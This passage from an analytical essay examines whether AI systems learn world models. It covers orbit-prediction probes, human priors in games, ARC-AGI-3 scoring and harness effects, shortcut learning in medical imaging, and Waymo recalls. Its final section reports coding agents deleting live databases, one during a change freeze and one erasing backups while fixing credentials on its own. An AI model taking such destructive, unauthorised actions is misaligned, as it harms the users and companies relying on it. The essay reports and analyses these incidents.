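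This is the closest the study comes to testing a broadly trained model, and it is weak evidence. An LLM had to recognize an unlabeled quantity from ten values and then write 450 predictions, so a model that had learned the law could still fail at either step. Vafa and colleagues did not run the full probe on these models because it would have been expensive and they could not fine-tune them. The models also date from the first half of 2025. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team asked only whether AI had developed world models yet, not whether it could.

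### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may damage the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment and also tried keeping the network's weights fixed and training only a linear probe to predict the physical quantity.

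On orbits outside the training distribution, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the inverse-square pattern was above 0.90 before fine-tuning and about 0.05 after. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had made the deeper layers drop features that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on ones that stay constant, such as mass.

In another of their experiments, the fine-tuning results were misleading in the opposite direction. A network had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova, but after fine-tuning it estimated the explosion's energy quite accurately, so that accuracy must have come mostly from the fine-tuning.

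These results seriously challenge the claim that the orbit network had learned nothing like the inverse-square law. But they don't refute Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe, which was designed to measure how a network generalizes when someone adapts it to a new task. Engineers often adapt networks by fine-tuning them. If fine-tuning erases the physics a network has learned, that physics doesn't carry over to the new task, even if a probe could have found it beforehand.

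The damage from fine-tuning may depend on the task. When Vafa and colleagues increased fine-tuning from 10 steps to 500 in Othello, the transformer's R-IB fell only from 0.78 to 0.71, so excessive fine-tuning probably doesn't explain its low scores there.

### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the design of the original network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a random starting vector. Before training, the network had no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an *R*² of only about 0.86. Orbits came out as fuzzy clouds, and a network can't compute a force that depends on distance without measuring distance accurately.

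Using a simpler dataset of waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this spatial map depends on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*<sup>−1.15</sup> *V*<sup>1.33</sup>.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Lengthening the vectors beyond about eight dimensions made little difference. When the experimenters scaled up to 7,000 bins and 100 million tokens, more data helped less and less, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

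The researchers then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors now built up as it predicted one position after another, until some planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs fixed this, because the network learned to predict from slightly wrong positions. With these changes, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with bins.

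The network still did not consistently learn Newton's solution. When it could use the previous 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), and the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it could use only two positions, the probes recovered the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

A standard formula for simulating motion shows why two positions have this effect. If *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the planet's position at step *t*, *a* is its acceleration and Δ*t* is the time between steps, then

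*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ≈ 2*r*<sub>*t*</sub> − *r*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *a*(Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The network then only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse instead, which gave more accurate predictions because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction alone therefore favours Kepler's solution whenever the input covers enough of the orbit.

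Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would perform better under conditions unlike those in its training. That seems likely, but their evidence from linear probes shows only that the network encodes the force, not that it would generalize correctly from a few examples of it.

The experimenters' task was also easier than the original, because every orbit had the same central mass, while in the original data the heaviest stars were ten times as massive as the lightest. Two positions show where a planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted the original orbits accurately. The experimenters chose two positions because they already knew from Newton's law that two would be enough for their task.

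## People and machines in unfamiliar games

Unlike Liu and colleagues' network, people playing a new video game have nobody to pick out the relevant information for them, but they can often work out what the game is about within a few minutes. Psychologists have measured how much of that speed comes from players' prior knowledge. Researchers now also test AI models on games without instructions, which allows a fairly direct comparison with people.

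### Hiding what things are

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a small platform game. The player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, pick up a key and take it to a door. The experimenters told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as they could. They then changed the game, mostly by redrawing objects so that they no longer looked like what they were. The shortest path to the goal stayed the same, and 120 new players tried each version.

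| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures (ice cream for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space filled with ladder-like and platform-like textures | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
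| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the whole screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had the same effect.

The pictures help players guess the aim of the game. In the original version, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

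Dubey and colleagues conclude that very general knowledge matters most. They rank first the idea that things that stand out are worth exploring, and second the idea that things that look alike behave alike. But each version of the game that removed one of these cues also removed another. Hiding the blocks among decoys added 3.4 minutes to the playing time of the plain-block version, and making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes to that of the textured version. Compared with the original game, plain blocks alone added 2.5 minutes and textures alone added 2.9. By these figures, the four cues matter about equally.

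Removing all the cues at once added about 18 minutes, compared with a total of about 12 for the four separate removals. This suggests that players who lose one cue partly make up for it with the others, much as people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment coped with damaged photographs. The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty, since many players gave up on that version.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the experimenters tested a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, on a smaller game. Its performance hardly changed when they hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or what could be climbed, but it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this is because the agent used a convolutional network, whose design includes a version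 of the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish another small game and 6,500 after the experimenters redrew it without familiar pictures. The program needed about four million for each version. People were still roughly 600 times more efficient on the redrawn game, so knowing what a ladder looks like can explain only a small part of their advantage.

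The same knowledge can mislead people. In one very simple game, players saw a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Heading for the princess was a shortcut, a rule that had presumably worked in other games but failed in this one.

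### Planning with a simplified picture

Even a player who recognises everything on the screen has to decide which of it to think about. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a simplified picture of a task and choose that picture by balancing its usefulness against its complexity. For a maze, they define

value of a picture = *U* − number of obstacles in the picture.

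*U* measures how well the best plan for the simplified maze works in the real one. Each step carries a penalty of 1, the same as keeping an obstacle in mind.

Suppose the goal is ten steps to the right of the start, and obstacle A blocks the direct route. Going above A would take 12 steps, but obstacle B blocks that route. Going below A takes 14 steps. Obstacle C is in a far corner. A plan fixes one move for each position, so anyone following a plan that runs into an obstacle stays stuck there.

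| Obstacles in the picture | What the plan does in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs into A and never arrives | Very low |
| A | Turns upwards, runs into B and never arrives | Very low |
| A and B | Goes below A in 14 steps | −14 − 2 = −16 |
| A, B and C | Goes below A in 14 steps | −14 − 3 = −17 |

The best picture contains A and B but not C. Although the player never goes near B, it belongs in the picture because it is the reason the player goes the other way. An obstacle is worth including only if leaving it out would add more than one step to the player's route.

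To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people move a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, the players rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the theory predicted they would keep in mind.

A stricter test used mazes with obstacles like B, which mattered for the plan but lay far from the best path. After finishing, players saw two places and said which one had contained an obstacle. The theory predicted both how accurate and how confident they were. To rule out simpler explanations, the experimenters showed a second group the same patterns for the same length of time without asking them to plan, and had a third group follow a trail of crumbs along an earlier player's path. The theory still helped explain the planners' memories after the experimenters accounted for what these two groups remembered.

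These results are good evidence that people leave out much of what they see, but they don't explain how people know what to leave out. Ho and colleagues got their predictions by having a computer make a plan with every possible picture of the maze, 128 of them for seven obstacles. That is far more work than planning once with the whole maze. They acknowledge that they don't know how people find a good picture with so little work. This question is the broad version of the frame problem.

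Leaving the wrong thing out of a plan can be dangerous outside a maze. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives the example of a driver who overtakes while thinking only about the car in front. Ignoring the cars in the passing lane simplifies the plan but could cause a crash.

### Rules that are too simple

People also simplify when they learn rules from examples, and this often leads them to wrong answers. In a review of human generalization, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) describe an experiment in which people and rats learned to sort objects into two categories. A single feature decided the category in one version, while the other required combining two features. With enough training, people and rats learned both versions equally well. On new objects, the rats did about as well as in training on both versions, but people's accuracy fell substantially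 when they had to combine the features.

In a similar experiment, about a third of the people relied on a simple rule even though it clearly didn't fit the categories well. People learning how one quantity depends on another also tend to treat a curved relationship as a straight line. Once people have learned which feature matters, they find it hard to switch when a different one becomes relevant.

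Thalmann and Schulz argue that people begin a task by guessing which aspects are relevant and ignoring the rest. This lets them learn from very few examples if they guess well, but it can hide the real pattern from them if they don't. Neural networks don't have the same limits on attention and can use regularities in many features at once. They may therefore find a pattern that people miss, but they may equally pick up a shortcut.

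Both people and networks therefore prefer simple rules, but they differ in which rules they find simple. People's preference suits many everyday tasks, where one prominent feature often decides the answer. It also means human performance is an imperfect standard for knowing what matters, and a fair comparison has to use tasks that are new to both people and networks.

### Games without instructions

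Thalmann and Schulz name the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a first step towards such a comparison. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced this set of coloured-grid puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid.

The puzzles eventually became familiar to AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids as plain numbers. The model correctly named the colours that the puzzles assign to those numbers, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, takes this as strong evidence that the model was trained on a lot of data from the benchmark.

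Its replacement, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 new games that the foundation's own studio designed. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Another has coloured mechanisms that the player lengthens, shortens and rotates by clicking on the right cells.

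The first level of each game is easy and shows the player how the game works. Later levels combine several rules, so a player who got through the first by luck will probably get stuck.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on core knowledge, such as that objects persist, that shapes have an inside, and that some things pursue goals. This is like removing the keys and ladders from Dubey and colleagues' experiment but keeping the distinct objects. People can't use what they have learned from other games, but they can still use some of the most general knowledge that makes them fast.

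### What counts as a human score

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them all.

Scores depend on how many actions a player uses, as well as on whether the player finishes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores

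(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Each level is scored by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the machine's number and squaring the result. A machine that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%, so blind trial and error earns almost no credit. Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted by 1, level 2 by 2, and so on. In a game of five levels, a machine that completes the first three in the baseline number of actions and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%.

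At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, the foundation published figures with a more lenient baseline, roughly the middle performer among people who had completed the level. With that baseline, the best launch score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

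A score of 100% is well above what most people would get, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given the scoring. The launch models still scored far below 48%.

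Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games that developers can't see, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differed because of the harness.

### What the model gets to remember

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In these games, it turns each frame into text, passes the model's action to the game, and determines what information from earlier turns stays in the model's input. Some harnesses also provide tools, such as the ability to run code.

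OpenAI looked into this after its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old messages, which it calls compaction, instead of deleting them. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

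ARC Prize tested Astra with both kinds of harness at several levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting the record.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
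| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with the most reasoning in the Standard harness. The title goes too far, though, because the harness contained no solutions to the games. The same model had to work out the rules in both harnesses, which differed in how much of its earlier work it could use.

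Human players keep their memories between moves, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the test people took. The results suggest that Astra lost most of the points it missed in the Standard harness because it lost information it had already worked out, and that it could learn the rules of these games when it kept that information.

But the Standard harness may also test whether a model can tell what matters, because the model has to decide what to write down before it knows which details later levels will depend on. A player who understands what matters should write better notes, and Astra's notes evidently left out things it needed. However, OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so Astra may have written poor notes more because it was working in an unfamiliar way than because it misjudged what was relevant. The scores alone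 are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and outsiders can't inspect what the Provider Adapter retained because OpenAI keeps the reasoning hidden.

A harness can also contain knowledge about the games themselves, which is a more serious problem. Duke University researchers developed a harness on a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. People had worked out part of what mattered and built it into the harness. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every user of a company's models.

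### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games.

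This is a remarkable change from the four million key presses of Dubey and colleagues' program, but the comparison with people needs some care because the score counts actions and ignores thinking. People were under time pressure, with a 20-minute soft limit for each game, and could press a key to see what happened with almost no effort. A model can think at length before each move. People may therefore use more actions partly because it is easier for them to learn by acting than by thinking at length. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

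Practice on similar games may also raise scores. The private games are new, but their general format has been public since 2025, so a company could train its models on large numbers of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports on a test of Claude Opus 5 with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

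Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of this kind, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The result is for Opus 5 and may not hold for Astra. Human players have had practice too, since most have probably played many video games. ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made that practice less useful, but they could not do the same for training data they had never seen.

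### Seeing objects in a grid of numbers

People in these tests see a coloured picture and can pick out the objects without effort. The models receive the grid as text, so they have to find the objects among 4,096 cells. Dubey and colleagues gave people a similar handicap by hiding objects among decoy blocks.

Researchers disagree about how much perception matters. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that perception does not limit frontier models, since Opus 4.6 could nearly master a game through the same text interface once it had the right strategy. This is weak evidence about the other games, one of which the model still couldn't play at all.

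*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main limit is perception rather than planning. Its agent, SARBLOH, writes search programs in Python once it has understood a scene. In November 2026, the paper reported that the agent had cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, for a score of 59.4%. A second run, with a briefing and a map switched on, scored 63.5%. On the levels it cleared in the first run, the agent typically used about 77% as many actions as the human baseline. So it played well on most levels that it understood and lost many of its points on levels it never finished.

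That pattern fits the argument about perception, but it would also fit an agent that sees the objects but fails to work out the rules that govern them. These scores can't be compared directly with Astra's, because the public games are easier and anyone can study them while building an agent.

### Looking at the learned model itself

Astra's notes give some idea of what it learned. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact code of its own, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions to take in which order. When the testers gave it a different harness that let it run programs, it wrote one to find a route through the maze with guards, then added rules for combat and for the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. *Schema* (2026) bases an agent on the same approach. The agent learns about unknown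 environments by writing programs that describe them.

A program that predicts where the patrols will be after a given move is a world model by any definition in the debate. On the scale Mitchell borrowed from Andreas, it comes close to a simulator. It also looks like the explicit, structured knowledge Marcus has asked for, although a neural network wrote it. LeCun's claim that almost no AI agent can predict the results of its own actions is hard to defend for games like these. His claim about the physical world is less affected, because every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules, no randomness and a screen that converts easily into symbols. LeCun already makes an exception for tasks that consist mainly of manipulating symbols.

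The model wrote these notes, but they may not reflect how it chooses its moves. An intervention, as with Othello-GPT, would be more convincing. Experimenters could change one rule in the notes, such as reversing the direction in which a control rotates an object, and check whether the model's next moves change to match. ARC Prize does not report such a test.

Lu and colleagues' point about incomplete models applies here too, since a player can finish a maze without learning about the patrols in a corner it never visits. A test of the world model itself should therefore include questions about things the player didn't need to know to win.

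*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) separates learning from winning in this way. In its benchmark, AutumnBench, players first interact with an environment and then face tasks that test what they have learned about it. The experimenters tested people recruited online and five reasoning models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

The comparison also included an agent with access to the program that runs each environment. This agent doesn't have to discover any rules, so if it fails a task that people can do, an accurate simulator isn't enough, and part of the difficulty is knowing which predictions to ask for. The models are all from 2025, long before Astra, so their results are weak evidence about the newest systems. Giving Astra the same two phases would show whether its notes describe how a whole environment works or mainly the parts it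 needed to win.

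## Failures seen in deployed systems

Failures on the road or in a company's software show that AI systems also miss what matters outside the laboratory, but the records of these failures rarely show why. Investigators usually have a record of a single event, often written by the company whose system failed. In a game, by contrast, experimenters can restart a level, change one rule and see what the player does differently. Medical images are also easier to study, because researchers can run the same X-rays through a network as often as they like. However, the networks they have studied most closely were research models. These were tested on real patients' X-rays, but doctors weren't relying on them.

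### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the CNNs on new X-rays from both places and from a patient care network in Indiana. The score was again how often a CNN ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score about 0.5.

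A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on those from Indiana. The first score was so high partly because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH one would score 0.861.

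Scored separately, the network got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so its 0.815 at Indiana was no worse than either. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore mostly shows how much the difference between hospitals had inflated the first score, and doesn't show that the network read Indiana's X-rays badly.

To test whether the hospital cue also did harm, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate the same in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

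| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Score at the same two institutions | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks trained on the four unbalanced sets all scored higher than the network trained on the balanced set at the institutions they had learned from, and lower in Indiana. This matches the camel calculation, with the hospital in place of the background. Each Indiana score is rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the margins of error for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap, so the consistent pattern across the four sets is more convincing than any single score.

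A separate network could identify which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify its source.

Even a network trained at a single hospital could use where an X-ray was taken as a clue to pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of files had inverted colours. The researchers learned this only afterwards, when they looked through the images themselves.

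Testing a network at a new hospital would not reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that such a network might miss patients in an emergency department who don't have a tube yet. These patients most need a diagnosis, but the network could still score well at each hospital because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes.

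Covid classifiers had a similar problem, because researchers often took their Covid X-rays from one collection and the rest from others. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes how DeGrave and colleagues used artificially generated images, and maps of the parts of each X-ray that influenced the output, to find out what such a network relied on. For most X-rays, the network used areas outside the lungs.

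*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* describes a network trained to distinguish X-rays of Covid patients from those of healthy people. The experimenters then tested it using healthy people's X-rays from a different collection. It recognised 96% of the Covid X-rays but classified almost none of the healthy people's X-rays as healthy. When the experimenters swapped the two healthy collections, it classified 1% of the healthy X-rays correctly. The network may have learned that "healthy" meant "from the first collection", though these scores don't show which property of the pictures it used.

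### Medical exams without the picture

General-purpose models now get high scores on medical exams that include images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stress-tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks. The models often still chose the right answer without the image, and trivial changes to the prompt could change their answers. In one example, a model answered correctly with no image and with the answer options shuffled.

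A model that answers correctly without the image hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut, because the text of the question may describe the patient well enough for a doctor to make a good guess too. The model may also have seen the question in training, or learned which diagnoses exam writers tend to ask about. In each case, the score is weak evidence that the model can read an X-ray. The paper also found that a model could invent a convincing explanation for its answer with no image to base it on, which is harder to excuse.

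Relying on the text is a more serious failure when the image contradicts it. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems on 32 real patient cases, and 19 physicians reviewed all 224 grades. It reports that models relied on a misleading patient history over correct imaging and stopped reading an image after the first finding. The models gave their wrong answers fluently and without expressing doubt.

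The two results suggest that models give the written history too much weight compared with the picture, which is claim 3. But ClinEdge deliberately collects unusual cases on which models fail, so it can't show how often this happens with ordinary patients. One of its authors works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unreleased cases. Radiologists also make the second mistake, often enough to have a name for it, "satisfaction of search".

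Some medical judgements are more robust. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) altered the stories around clinical cases for GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. All four remained equally good at recognising urgent cases. When the experimenters introduced contradictions, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases in which the other three models stayed correct. Such errors therefore vary between models of the same generation, much as D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification would suggest.

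### The car that got out of the school bus's way

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, contains Waymo's explanation of why it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.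 Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

This is unusually good evidence about a cause, because Waymo's engineers could examine the software's decisions. The car had stopped or begun to stop for the bus, so it had not simply failed to see it. It gave too much weight to keeping out of the way, which is sensible in most traffic but was wrong here, as in claim 3. However, the engineers had deliberately built in the aim of not blocking buses, so the error may come partly from how people ranked two goals. It therefore doesn't clearly show what a neural network learns from data.

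Waymo's explanation may also have been incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

At least one of the later incidents involved a mistake by a human. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the event, but investigators have not yet determined its probable cause. A list of violations would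 not distinguish this event from the cases in which the software itself moved the car out of the way.

Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. Their drivers presumably knew what flashing lights on a school bus mean, so, as with the car wash question, the mistake alone doesn't show a lack of knowledge.

It is also hard to tell how often the cars make this mistake. Citations and complaints cover only failures that somebody noticed. Media reports prompted NHTSA's first investigation, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many buses the cars stopped for correctly. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but its report to NHTSA gives no figures.

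Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Even if that is right, it is an average over all driving. A good average can hide poor performance in rare situations, as with the waterbirds on land.

### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some drove past signs that closed a ramp, and others drove between cones that closed a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars put too much priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation fits claim 3 and the second fits claim 1.

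Waymo may have written "and/or" because different cars failed for different reasons. Its remedy addressed both possibilities by improving how the cars recognised construction zones and giving those zones more priority. Rivers reports 11 more incidents with closed lanes after the remedy, between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California then banned the cars from its freeways.

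A separate recall concerned a Waymo car that seems to have recognised what mattered and then lost track of it. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car correctly stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its system had not properly retained the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight.

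The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline but gives less detail. If the fuller account is right, this failure is closer than the school bus case to a gap in a world model. A person would assume that the officer was still there behind the traffic and that the order to stop still applied. The car represented the order well enough to obey it at first, and failed only when it had to keep track of an officer it could no longer see.

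### Agents that deleted what their users needed

Coding agents are LLMs that can run commands on a company's computers. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The freeze was a direct statement of what mattered, unlike the distractors and unstated facts in the text experiments.

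In other cases, agents caused damage as a side effect of an ordinary job. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a new website on the same infrastructure as his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the platform's live database.

Accounts differ even on whether the data was recovered. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* says that Amazon's cloud service restored it. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), says that Grigorev lost it. The data could count as lost for the hours it was missing, but someone who read only the summary would think the loss was permanent.

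The next month, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, according to Notebookcheck. When its credentials didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem itself and deleted the database in nine seconds. The same command also erased the backups because the cloud provider's system allowed it to, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours.

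### Three explanations for one deletion

The PocketOS agent may have understood that companies need their live databases but believed that it was deleting part of the test copy. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another AI-generated summary, leans towards this explanation, saying that the agent misinterpreted its task. People make this kind of mistake too. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted its live database because he thought he was working on a different server.

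Alternatively, the agent may have had the knowledge it needed and not used it. When asked about the deletion afterwards, it wrote "I violated every principle I was given", which Live Science quoted in the title of its article. This shows that the model could connect its instructions with the deletion when asked. Wu and colleagues found the same thing when they asked models separately about facts the models had ignored during a task. But the agent wrote its statement after learning of the damage, and a model that had never touched the database could probably write a similar confession from the same record, so the statement is weak evidence about what the agent represented during those nine seconds.

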